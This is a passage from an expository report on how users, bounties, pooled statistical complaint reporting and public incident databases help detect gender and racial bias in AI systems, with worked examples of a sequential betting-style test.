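Researchers have built tools to help users compare their own judgments with a system's. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes one of them, IndieLabel, which is for auditing software that classifies text, such as a filter that decides whether a comment is toxic. Few people will label thousands of comments for an audit, so the user labels a small number. The tool then uses collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, to predict how that person would label the rest. The user can then compare this much larger set of labels with the filter's decisions. However, the predictions are likely to be worst for people whose judgments are unusual, and they are some of the people a user audit most needs.

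*WeAudit* does something similar for image generators, but relies on people rather than predictions. A user tries a prompt, looks at the pictures, and can compare them side by side with the results of a second prompt. The user then thinks about whom the pictures might harm and files a report, which other users can discuss and check.

On the report form, users describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like if the problem were fixed. The suggested fix often makes clearer what bothered the user, even if developers never carry it out. Users also tag the kind of harm and the group affected, and can tick a box if the problem concerns their own identity or people they know.

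WeAudit's creators tested it with 45 students at an American university, who looked for bias in Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator. The students audited for 40 minutes and could then use the discussion forum for three weeks. They filed 164 reports, 74% of which compared two or more prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the pictures for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. The student wrote that this would be "unfair for people like me who come from Pakistan".

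The Pakistani student's report is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence because each prompt produced only about six pictures. If all six pictures of a "professor" showed men and two of the six pictures of a "teaching assistant" did, a difference that large would turn up by chance about 6% of the time. To check the report, a developer would need a few hundred pictures for each prompt.

The students mostly looked for biases that experts already look for. Race accounted for 37% of their tags for affected groups and gender for 32%. WeAudit's examples probably contributed to this. One student read an example about professional and unprofessional hairstyles and immediately filed a report about professional and unprofessional headshots. WeAudit also showed users which topics others had neglected, which led at least one to look at how the model depicted disabled people.

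The researchers paid 84 people online to check the reports. In a few cases, most of the checkers couldn't see why the output was harmful, although every member of the research team could. The researchers suspect that those reports came from students whose groups were rare among the checkers. A company that kept only the reports most checkers understood would miss some of the harms it had asked users to find.

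Ten people who evaluate AI products for a living then reviewed the reports. All of them could imagine using the side-by-side comparison with their own users, and one said "I learned so much just from skimming through all these reports". But the reports were about somebody else's product, which the reviewers weren't being asked to fix. The study doesn't show that such reports lead to better models, and companies have other reasons for not acting on what users find.

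### Knowledge that outsiders don't have

Local knowledge matters more in *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a study based on four workshops with 22 public school educators on O'ahu. Hawai'i requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and its teachers are adopting AI quickly.

Zhao and colleagues asked ChatGPT about Captain James Cook's relationship with Hawai'i. Its answer described the islanders welcoming Cook at first, tensions growing, and the visit ending "tragically" with his death. It left out that Cook had tried to kidnap the island's ruling chief and that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. A teacher who knows the history can spot the omission in one reading, but a matched-pair test that swaps names would miss it if ChatGPT gave everyone the same one-sided answer.

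The educators wanted tools that would flag bad answers, identify their sources, and show whether an answer reflected a Western account or Native Hawaiian experience. Because genealogy is important in Hawaiian culture, they also wanted to trace where a source's knowledge came from and how people had passed it on, so an ordinary web link wouldn't have been enough. Zhao and colleagues conclude that communities should do this kind of auditing together and help decide who takes part and what the audit is for. The workshops produced designs rather than a finished tool, so it isn't known how many errors teachers would catch with one or whether they would have time to use it.

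### Adding AI help

Human auditors are slow, and a chatbot can receive an endless variety of questions. Park and colleagues, some of whom work at eBay, tested how AI assistants changed the work of 71 auditors. One assistant suggested things to try, another flagged possible failures in the answers, and a third drafted the report. For comparison, each auditor also worked without the assistants.

In a September 2026 study, the average share of attempts that made the system fail rose from 4.0% to 14.2% when auditors used AI assistants, and individual auditors tried a wider range of approaches. The study covered shopping chatbots and many kinds of failure, so it doesn't show that AI help more than triples the amount of gender or racial bias people find.

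The auditors also often accepted the assistants' judgments and draft reports with little change. This matters more for bias than for most faults. If a shopping chatbot invents a product's battery life, an AI model can check the specification as well as a person can. But a Pakistani student or a Hawaiian teacher is worth asking about bias because they may see something the models and their developers don't. If they approve whatever the assistant has flagged, the company gets the assistant's opinion instead of theirs. An easy precaution would be to have auditors write down their own judgment before they see the assistant's.

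Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who work on responsible AI. Besides a summary of the failures, the practitioners wanted to know what the auditors had and hadn't covered, how each finding had come about, and whether the same attack still worked after a fix. They also said that somebody would have to evaluate and maintain the auditing assistants, which are AI systems with faults of their own.

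### Bias bounties

Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security holes. A bias bounty applies the idea to bias, usually as a contest with a deadline and judges. Twitter (2021) announced what it called the industry's first, which ran for a week from July 30, 2021. The company gave entrants its cropping model and code, so they could test it as much as they liked. Judges scored each entrant's code and explanation of why the problem mattered, and the points varied by type of harm.

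The winning entry asked how the model's choice would change if a face were different in some way, which Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* calls a counterfactual approach. The entry found that the model favored slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces. The runner-up showed that the model rarely picked people with white hair out of a group, and also studied group photographs that included people with disabilities. The third-place entry showed that the model favored English over Arabic writing in memes, and another entry found that it favored emojis with lighter skin.

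Yee and colleagues had compared only Black and white men and women, so most of the bounty's findings were new. They are probably the best evidence that outsiders look where a company's own researchers don't. The bounty was also cheap, with prizes totaling $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021).

By then, Twitter was already phasing out the software. The findings mattered mainly to other companies, because similar models were in wide use and Twitter's was trained on public data. A company takes little risk in opening up a model it is already retiring. Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, thought the contest mostly showed how powerless regulators were.

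In 2022, Ira Globus-Harris, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth proposed a stricter type of bounty that doesn't rely on judges' opinions. An entrant must name a group for which the current model does badly and supply a model that does better for that group. The organizer checks the claim against data and accepts the entry only if the claim is correct.

Suppose that a speech-recognition model gets 30% of words wrong when older Black women speak, and an entrant's model gets 20% wrong. If the result holds up, the entry both proves the problem exists and fixes it, because the company can use the new model for those speakers and keep the old one for everybody else. If older Black women account for 5% of all the speech, the overall error rate falls by half a percentage point (0.05 × 10), and nobody else's results get worse.

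This works when there is a right answer to check against, such as an accurate transcript. It wouldn't have helped Wang, because no data set contains the correct professional version of her face. An entrant also has to be able to build a model, which rules out most of the people who notice bias in daily life.

Other organizers have run or planned bounties. Bias Buccaneers, which OECD OPSI profiles, involved Microsoft and Oracle in its first bounty. Humane Intelligence announced a series of ten and offered $10,000 in prizes for the first. Entrants had to build a model that predicts whether a prompt will draw out problems such as biased answers. Beginners were welcome, but the task did not involve ordinary users reporting what they had noticed.

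### Who takes part and what it costs them

The people who do most of the auditing are rarely typical users. In the cropping case, seven of the ten people who tweeted most had a technical or research background. WeAudit's testers were all students because its creators did not want to burden marginalized communities with an early version.

An unrepresentative group is a serious problem for measuring how common a bias is, but much less of a problem for discovering one. One person who reads Arabic can notice that a model ignores Arabic. The organizer has to find that person, and recruiting through an existing group, as Zhao and colleagues did with schools, is likely to work better than waiting for volunteers. Some people would also rather help in smaller ways, such as commenting. Seven of the nine most frequent commenters on WeAudit's forum had filed only one or two reports.

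Payment is harder to get right. The students tried about five sets of prompts for every report they filed, and some who filed few reports made the most valuable observations. Paying per report would shortchange them. One practitioner worried that if companies paid for exploring, some people would only pretend to explore. Contests avoid this problem by paying only the winners, but that is better for the company than for the entrants. Paying by the hour for a supervised session, with a bonus for problems found in neglected areas, seems fairer. Some people would make little effort, but a company with the money to train an image generator can afford to pay them too.

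Auditors may also have to look at disturbing material or, worse, invent it. Park and colleagues mention the psychological burden of inventing harmful scenarios. An AI assistant can do some of this, though somebody still has to look at the results. WeAudit's form has a box for marking violent or graphic images, which can warn the next reader, but the person who generated them has already seen them. Many bias audits only involve harmless requests, such as for salary advice or a headshot. But a Black auditor who spends an afternoon collecting demeaning pictures of Black people is doing unpleasant work, and should be able to stop without losing pay.

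Informal audits also depend heavily on what spreads online. In January 2019, 20 months before Madland's post, a user pointed out that Twitter's preview of a news story had cut off the heads of two women but not those of two men. The same software cropped the images in both cases, and Shen and colleagues note that the users who started the two audits had similarly large followings. But only a handful of people joined the 2019 audit, and nothing changed.

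The amount of attention a complaint gets isn't a good sign of whether it is right, either. Business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of companies that wouldn't buy advertising. Their complaints got a lot of publicity, but their lawsuits failed for lack of evidence. Users of Booking.com showed that a hotel given the worst possible marks still scored 2.5 out of 10, and hardly anybody outside the site noticed. Neither case concerned gender or race, but there is no obvious reason why attention would be a better sign of which complaints about those are right.

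A reporting form should help, because a company can read every report, popular or not. But it doesn't remove the problem entirely, since several practitioners who reviewed WeAudit's reports said they would prioritize those that had surprised other users. One explained that surprise showed how people would react if somebody posted the same output on Twitter.

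## The case for pooling individual reports and testing them statistically

A user audit starts when somebody notices that an output is wrong. People rejected by a hiring tool usually can't tell whether the decision was wrong, because each sees only their own rejection. But their combined reports may show a pattern. If Black women make up 10% of the people a tool screens but file 24% of the complaints about unfair rejections, that gap needs an explanation.

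Dai and colleagues call this idea *aggregated individual reporting*. Under their definition, people report their own experiences with one system, and an administrator combines the reports over time to learn how that system behaves. The administrator also commits to acting on certain findings.

The reports need to be about the same system, because reports about fifty different hiring tools can't show that one of them is biased. They need to be collected continuously, because developers keep changing their models and a single survey goes out of date. The organization running the test also needs to define what would count as a problem before it sees the results, because otherwise it can always choose a definition that excludes what it found.

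The action taken on pooled reports can be modest. In one example, a hospital collects doctors' comments on an AI scribe, which writes up appointments. If the comments showed that the scribe often got medication schedules wrong, the hospital would warn its staff and tell the company. In a hypothetical example, a nonprofit collects reports from a bank's loan applicants and uses any pattern it finds as evidence for a discrimination case.

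The main advantage of pooling reports of gender and racial bias is that each reporter needs to know very little. An applicant only has to report that the tool rejected her and that she was qualified. She doesn't have to show that her gender or race affected the decision, which she couldn't do anyway.

Some projects have already pooled people's experiences with algorithms. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible, and that people who didn't speak English were affected most. FairFare pools pay data from rideshare drivers, and its statistics have influenced legislation. Both projects set out to measure something specific, which is easier than interpreting whatever complaints people send in.

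### Whether anybody does this yet

In June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no such mechanism in mainstream use for AI systems. None seems to have started since.

The nearest thing to a shared pool of reports is FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool that went online as a demo on July 1, 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that anyone can use it to report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. It is meant to send each report to every organization that needs it, but only a few were receiving reports at launch.

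FLARE-AI addresses a different problem, that reports stay with the organizations that first receive them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 existing reporting systems and finds little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. The FLARE-AI system writes reports in a standard machine-readable format, which would make pooling easier. But it doesn't store reports centrally, so any pooling would be up to the organizations that receive them.

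Other forms gather complaints about many systems. AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic discrimination* (2025) announced a form for reporting discrimination by any algorithm, and the German nonprofit promised to investigate the reports. The Algorithmic Justice League, a US advocacy group, has a similar form called *HARM REPORT*. The European Commission has opened two channels for reports under the EU's AI Act, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Any of these could prompt a useful investigation, but none appears to compare the people who complain about a system with everyone subject to it.

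### From a share of reports to a rate of harm

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents doesn't separate how often a system harms people from how many people use it and how readily they report incidents. A chatbot with a hundred times as many users as its rival will probably get more complaints even if it is safer.

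Three of the people behind the reporting proposal have also developed a statistical method for it. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the number of users by comparing the group's share (*s*) of the reports with its share (*s*₀) of the reference population, meaning everyone who could have reported.

In the hiring example, *s* is 24% and *s*₀ is 10%. Imagine 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 are Black women, and 500 reports, of which 120 come from Black women. Then 12% of the Black women reported something, compared with 5% of all applicants. Black women were therefore 2.4 times as likely to report, which is also 24% divided by 10%. The two ratios always match because of Bayes' rule, in which the vertical bar means "given":

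P(report | group) / P(report) = P(group | report) / P(group) = s / s₀

The next step is to get from reports to harm. Let *k* be the number of reports per harm in the whole reference population, P(report) / P(harm), and let *k*_G be the same figure for the group. Dividing each reporting rate by the matching *k* gives the rate of harm. The group's relative risk, which is how often the system harms the group divided by how often it harms the whole population, is then:

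relative risk = P(harm | group) / P(harm) = (s / s₀) ÷ (k_G / k)

If s / s₀ is at least β (beta) and k_G / k is at most *b*, the relative risk must be at least β / b. For example, if Black women's share of the reports is at least 1.5 times their share of the applicants, and they file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average applicant, then the tool harms them at least 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2 times as often as average.

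The reports can establish β, but somebody has to assume *b* or find it another way. The value of *b* reflects more than willingness to complain, because mistaken reports also count toward *k*. A group that often wrongly blames the tool therefore also has a high k_G.

The right β depends on the size of the group. If women are half of the applicants, a β of 1.5 would flag them only if they sent more than three-quarters of the reports. Yet a relative risk of only 1.2 would mean that the tool harms women 50% more often than men, because men's risk would then be 0.8 times the average.

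### A test that stays valid after every report

An administrator who wants to act quickly has to check the evidence often, but ordinary significance tests don't allow for repeated checks. Repeating a test after every new report raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many tasks at once does, and a false alarm is almost certain if the testing continues long enough.

Dai and colleagues avoid this with what they call a betting-style test. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from the group. The bet is fair if the group's true share of reports is β × s₀, and loses money on average if the share is lower. The gambler can expect to make money only if the share is higher, so their wealth measures the evidence that the group is overrepresented.

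After each report, the gambler's wealth changes by a factor of 1 + λ(x − βs₀). Here *x* is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't, and λ (lambda) is the stake, a number between 0 and 1. The test keeps track of the logarithm of the wealth, *W*, so that it can add instead of multiplying:

W after the report = W before it + ln(1 + λ(x − βs₀))

With β at 1.5 and *s*₀ at 10%, βs₀ is 0.15. If the stake is always 0.5, a report from a Black woman multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 1.425. Any other report multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.925. In logarithms, those are a gain of 0.354 and a loss of 0.078. If Black women send 24% of the reports, the average gain per report is:

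0.24 × 0.354 − 0.76 × 0.078 ≈ 0.0257

The threshold for raising an alarm is ln(number of groups / α), where α (alpha) is the acceptable chance of any false alarm. If the administrator tests 20 groups and accepts a 5% chance, the threshold is ln(20 / 0.05) = ln 400 ≈ 5.99, which means the gambler has to turn $1 into $400. At the average rate of growth, that takes about 5.99 / 0.0257 ≈ 230 reports, though by chance a real run could easily need 130 or 350.

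To see why constant checking is safe, suppose the group's true share is exactly 15%. The gambler's average return is then 0.15 × 1.425 + 0.85 × 0.925 = 1, so on average they neither gain nor lose. If they had a better than 1-in-400 chance of ever reaching $400, they could plan to stop there and would come out ahead on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of a false alarm for this group is therefore at most 1 in 400, however often anyone checks. This is called Ville's inequality. With 20 groups, the chance of any false alarm is at most 20 in 400, or 5%.

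Testing more groups requires relatively few additional reports, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. With 115 groups instead of 20, the threshold would rise from 5.99 to 7.74, and the example would take about 300 reports instead of 230. An administrator can therefore test combinations such as Black women over 55 without guessing beforehand which ones matter.

The actual method raises the stake after a report from the group and lowers it after any other report, and these adjustments tend to shrink as evidence builds up. The guarantee holds as long as each stake depends only on earlier reports. Someone who knew the true shares in the example would pick a fixed stake of about 0.71 and need about 215 reports, so 0.5 was a reasonable guess.

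The administrator can also rerun the test on the same reports with a higher β to find out how large the gap is. In the example, the test would eventually flag Black women at values of β close to 2.4. With *b* still at 1.25, that would put their relative risk at about 1.9.

### What the test found in vaccine reports

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on a case where the answer was already known: Covid-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, among young men. They ran the test on the myocarditis reports in the US government's vaccine database, in the order the reports had arrived. They divided people by age and sex into 29 groups, set β at 2, and accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm.

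The betting-style test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241 reports. The flag for boys came later at least partly because regulators didn't authorize the vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. Studies confirmed young men as the worst-affected group only after both dates. When the researchers shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, the test raised an alarm within the first 100 reports in about 80 of them.

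This is a good result, but the researchers knew in hindsight to look at myocarditis. They suggest that doctors' early case reports would have led an administrator to do the same, which is plausible. But a chatbot's users could complain about thousands of things, so it would be harder to know which complaints to count together.

Vaccines are also an unusually easy case because the government tracks who gets them. Even so, the researchers had only separate figures for age and for sex, and had to estimate each combination by multiplying the two. They couldn't test for differences by race because the reports didn't include it.

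### What it found in mortgage data

The mortgage test is closer to the problem of AI bias. It used 2019 data from an investigation by the news site The Markup, which had found racial gaps in loan approvals even after accounting for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues narrowed the data to conventional loans at three of the largest lenders. They counted a rejection as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to their income, and divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age.

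The researchers simulated the reports because nobody had filed any. In one version, 90% of rejected applicants with healthy debt levels complained, but only 10% of those in the worst financial shape did. In another, every rejected applicant complained. In the least helpful version, the people in the worst shape complained most, so many of the reports came from people the lender had good reason to reject. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting-style test flagged its first group.

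| β | Healthy applicants complain most | Everyone rejected complains | Healthy applicants complain least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The number of reports needed to raise an alarm rises steeply with β. At β = 1.8, when healthy applicants complained most, one of the 100 simulated runs still hadn't raised an alarm after 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it later.

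However, a low β gives a weak guarantee. In these simulations, the group that complained most readily filed between 1.4 and 2.7 times as many reports per harm as average, depending on the version. With β at 1.2, the formula guarantees a relative risk of only 0.86 at best (1.2 / 1.4) and 0.44 at worst (1.2 / 2.7). Both figures are below 1, so the guarantee doesn't rule out that the group was harmed less than average. To guarantee a relative risk of 1.2, the administrator would need a β between about 1.7 and 3.2.

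The test did much better than its guarantee. At a β of 1.2, the first group it flagged had a true relative risk of 1.65 to 1.70 on average. That is encouraging, but the simulated applicants decided whether to complain based only on their debts. Real applicants also differ in how much they trust the process and whether they know how to complain, and either could vary by race.

A test that raises an alarm sooner can flag groups that are barely worse off than anyone else. The researchers also tried a simpler test that compares a group's number of reports with the number expected by chance, using an approximation that is reliable only for large numbers. At a β of 1.2, it needed 60 to 85 reports. But at 1.6, in the least helpful version, the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. The betting-style test needed six times as many reports and found groups with an average relative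 risk of 1.71.

Even a correct flag wouldn't prove that a lender discriminated, because the researchers calculated the rate of harm among all of a group's applicants, including those with heavy debts. Suppose a lender turns down 10% of applicants with healthy debts in every group. If 80% of one group has healthy debts and 40% of another does, the rates of harm are 8% and 4%, even though the lender treated applicants with healthy debts the same in both groups. Somebody would have to check for this before accusing the lender of discrimination.

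### Groups that complain more or less readily

The most serious objection is that the method relies on an assumption about *b*, and groups differ in how readily they report problems. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) measured these differences in requests for city services, such as calls about fallen trees.

This is difficult because a neighborhood with few reports might have few fallen trees or might have residents who don't call. Liu and colleagues got around this by using duplicate reports. The first call about a tree shows that it has fallen, and the number of further calls before an inspector arrives shows how readily people nearby report it. If ten fallen trees drew 20 further calls over a combined 100 days, the rate is 0.2 calls a day for each tree. On average, a tree would lie there about five days before anybody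 called.

They applied this method to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department. For the same type of problem, people in downtown Manhattan reported at about three times the rate of people in Queens. A hazardous tree typically went unreported for 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Reporting rates were higher in neighborhoods with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents, and lower in those with more Black residents.

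If people complain about hiring software in anything like the way they complain about trees, the bigger danger is that the test misses groups that suffer a lot of harm. Suppose a tool harms Black applicants twice as often as average, but they are half as likely to report it. Their share of the reports will then equal their share of the applicants, and the test will probably never flag them. So an administrator shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that a system is fair.

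One partial remedy is to adjust for how readily a group reports. If good evidence shows that a group reports at most half as readily as average, then *b* is 0.5 for that group, and a β of 0.6 guarantees a relative risk of 1.2. The derivation also holds for values below 1. If the group makes up 10% of applicants, the administrator would investigate once the test showed that the group sent more than 6% of the reports.

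Changes over time are also easier to interpret than levels, a point Mengesha and colleagues make about incident counts. If a group's ratio of shares doubles after a software update, and its readiness to report hasn't changed relative to everyone else's, its relative risk has doubled, whatever its readiness was. This inference fails if the update leads to a news story about bias, since the story would probably make the group more likely to report.

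It would be better to measure readiness to report directly, but the method based on duplicates can't easily do that here because a rejection email is private. Liu and colleagues say that the method works mainly for public problems that several people come across separately, and not for private ones such as bed bugs in an apartment. A deployer could instead take a fault that it knows affected everybody equally, such as an outage that lost a day's applications, and compare how many people in each group complained. This would be better than guessing, but the figure would be rough, because people may be quicker to report a lost form than an insulting answer.

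### False and organized complaints

People can also file reports in bad faith. Dai and colleagues consider attempts to manipulate a reporting system a serious concern, and mention review bombing, in which a crowd floods a site with hostile reviews.

If anyone can file a report, fake reports can easily skew the test's result. In the hiring example, 17 fake reports from one group would set off an alarm if they arrived first. After 400 honest reports, 10% of them from the group, it would take 57 fake ones. A dishonest company could also hide a real problem by adding fake reports from other people. If a group sends 24% of genuine reports, adding 60 fake ones for every 100 genuine ones cuts its share to 15%, which is too low for the test to flag at a β of 1.5.

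The statistical guarantee doesn't help much against a coordinated attack. It limits the chance of wrongly concluding that a group is overrepresented among the reports, but in a successful attack the group really is overrepresented. Dai and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that reports are independent of each other, and reports from a coordinated campaign are not.

In hiring and lending, deployers can guard against reporting campaigns fairly well because they know who applied. They can put a single-use code in each decision letter and accept one report per code, so a campaign would have to recruit real applicants. This wouldn't work as well for a free chatbot, where one person can open many accounts.

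Honest mistakes are less of a problem, as long as they aren't much more common in one group than in others. If the ratio of mistaken reports to harms is the same in every group, the mistakes cancel out in k_G / k. An alarm should normally lead to an investigation before a penalty. For a hiring tool, the obvious next step is a matched-pair test on the group flagged in the reports, since fake complaints can't affect the result of that test.

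### Unknown populations and small groups

The method requires data on who could have reported. A bank or an employer may have a good record of its applicants, but a chatbot company usually doesn't know its users' race. Mengesha and colleagues note that for most kinds of AI harm, figures on how many people are exposed either don't exist or aren't public.

Dai and colleagues reply, correctly, that an administrator can estimate the shares and update them as the population changes, but small errors matter. If Black women are 12.5% of the applicants instead of the estimated 10%, a β that looks like 1.5 is really 1.2. With *b* at 1.25, the guaranteed relative risk falls from 1.2 to 0.96, so the test no longer establishes that Black women face a higher risk. An administrator who is unsure of the shares should use the highest plausible estimate of the group's share, which makes false alarms less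 likely but delays real ones.

It also matters whose gender and race the report records. A mother, a father or a teacher could complain that a chatbot's stories leave out girls, so the complainer's own group reveals little about the harm. An administrator could instead sort complaints by whom the output depicted, but the reference population would then be all of the chatbot's stories, which only the developer could count. The method is therefore much better suited to harm that falls on the person reporting it.

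The test takes longer for small groups because it needs more reports overall. Suppose Native American women are 1% of applicants and 2.4% of reports, overrepresented by the same factor as Black women in the earlier example. With the same settings, the test would need about 2,650 reports instead of 230. Roughly 60 of those would have to come from Native American women, about as many as the test needed from Black women.

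Whether that is realistic depends on the size of the system. If a tool screens 100,000 people, wrongly rejects 5% of them, and 5% of those report it, the administrator gets 250 reports. That is about enough to find the problem affecting Black women, but finding the one affecting Native American women would take more than a million applicants. A large hiring platform might have that many, but a single employer almost certainly wouldn't. For small groups, a controlled test is usually better, because a tester can invent as many applicants as needed.

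### Asking people for their gender and race

The test can't work unless people give their gender and race when they report. Some will reasonably hesitate to give that information to a company they think has just discriminated against them. Anonymous reporting could reassure them, but Longpre and colleagues found that only 3 of the 12 existing systems they compared allowed it.

People who skip the question can also distort the result. Suppose Black women send 24 of every 100 reports, but half of them leave the question blank and everyone else answers. The administrator would then see 12 reports from Black women out of 88, or 13.6%. That is below the 15% the test needs at a β of 1.5, so a real problem would probably go undetected.

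The test doesn't need names, though. Each report could consist of a group and a single-use code, and an independent body could hold the reports so that the company sees only totals. If the employer already asks applicants for their gender and race on a separate form, the code could link to those answers so that nobody has to give them again. This would solve the problem of blank answers for everyone who filled in the original form, though applicants should know beforehand that their answers might be used this way.

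## The case for public records of AI incidents

Users' reports, taken together, might reveal that a hiring tool treats Black women badly, but the company that collects the reports may never tell anyone else. Supporters of public registers want such failures recorded where other developers can find them and avoid repeating them.

Public registers of AI incidents are modeled on aviation, where investigators publish the causes of crashes so that airlines and manufacturers can learn from them. The people who run the AI Incident Database, the best-known register, partly credit this practice for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. But crash investigators can examine the wreckage and flight recorders, while the editors of an AI register mostly have newspaper articles. Calculating the aviation death rate also requires knowing how many miles passengers fly, and the editors don't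 know how many people AI systems screen or advise.

The database began as a spreadsheet in 2018. Its director, Sean McGregor, explains in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) that he and his colleagues chose the word "incident" because "accident" and "failure" would have left out intentional harm.

### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a source to the AI Incident Database, and most people submit news articles. An editor then decides whether the source describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system played a part. The editor asks whether something specific happened, whether it would probably have happened without the AI, and whether the harm was more than an inconvenience. A near harm is a harm avoided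 by luck. It counts if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot's own safety system stops it.

When an event already has an entry, the editor attaches the new article to it as another "report", so a later lawsuit or apology doesn't create a second incident. The editor also writes a short summary and lists the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. The database records allegations, and its editors don't investigate whether they are true.

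A source that describes a danger but no specific event is classified as an "issue" rather than an incident. Atherton and McGregor also classify statistical disparities as issues, unless somebody can identify the events behind them. The finding by Born and colleagues that chatbots advise women to ask for lower salaries would therefore be an issue, because no real candidate received the advice, while Wang's single photograph is an incident. The rule makes sense for a list of events, but it excludes much of the best evidence of bias from the incident count.

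The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and OpenAI models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. An incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of human rights. A hazard could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't yet. Another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles. The OECD is still developing a way for the public to submit incidents.

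The third register is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Anyone can submit an entry, and AIAAIC reviews submissions before publishing them, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). The paper quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. This definition is a bad fit for a hiring tool that has turned women away for years unnoticed, because those rejections are neither sudden nor public. In practice, the register also accepts controversies, such as a complaint that Adobe had trained an image generator on competitors' pictures.

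### Amazon's hiring tool

*Incident 37* in the AI Incident Database documents one of the best-known cases of gender bias in AI, a tool that Amazon began building in 2014 to score job applicants. According to the entry, Amazon trained the tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it learned to prefer men. It marked down graduates of certain women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's". Amazon tried to remove the bias, couldn't be sure it had succeeded, and abandoned the project.

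The entry names Amazon as both developer and deployer, and lists the harmed parties as Amazon applicants and women applying to Amazon. In February 2026 it had 34 reports attached, but 30 of them date from 2018, and most retell a single Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). Dastin had spoken to five people familiar with the project. Some of the later reports are hardly about Amazon, such as a 2022 BBC story about a Cambridge University study of other hiring tools.

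The entry doesn't identify any woman the tool marked down. It doesn't give the number of applicants scored, the tool's error rate, or how many of the five possible stars a woman typically lost. Amazon could have measured that last figure with a matched-pair test, scoring the same résumés with and without the word "women's".

It isn't clear that the tool harmed anyone. According to the entry's summary, Amazon said recruiters never relied solely on the tool, which suggests that they sometimes looked at its scores. Fortune (2018) quotes a stronger denial: "This was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates." If that is true, the tool may never have kept a woman from getting a job, and the case might not qualify as an incident today, because the database's current rules normally exclude errors that stay inside testing. Amazon had an obvious reason to play down its use of the tool,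 and press reports can't settle whether it harmed anyone.

The entry is still useful without an error rate. Fortune reports that Amazon's engineers tried to make the tool ignore these signs of gender, but decided they couldn't stop it from finding new ones. A company that plans to train a screening tool on its past hires should know this. Fortune also reports that the tool made rather random recommendations, which the entry's summary leaves out. Amazon may have dropped the tool partly because it didn't work.

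### How many incidents concern gender or race

The AI Incident Database had numbered its incidents up to 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The OECD monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards in mid-September, many of them only hazards. When Mengesha and colleagues checked in spring 2026, it had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. In May 2024, AIAAIC had 905 incidents and the AI Incident Database had 657.

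None of these totals is broken down by gender and race. The closest figure comes from a language model's labels for 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database, about 60% of its total in July 2026. The model classified 115 of them, or 12%, as "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation". Each incident counts once, however many people it harmed, and gets one main category.

That category covers discrimination on any ground, including age and religion, so the share for gender and race must be smaller. But it leaves out systems that work worse for some groups, which have their own category under a broader heading. That heading also includes toxic content and contains 219 incidents, or 22%. Based on these labels, my best estimate is that roughly a tenth of the incidents involve gender or racial bias, with a fifth as a generous upper limit.

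The labels are uncertain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, which had extended them to 1,600 incidents by November 2026, says its team has only spot-checked them. For example, the model labeled the Amazon case "post-deployment", although Amazon denies that recruiters ever used the tool. Discrimination's share of incidents can also fall while discrimination gets worse, because other categories are growing. Fraud and manipulation made up a larger share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025.

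### Which events get in

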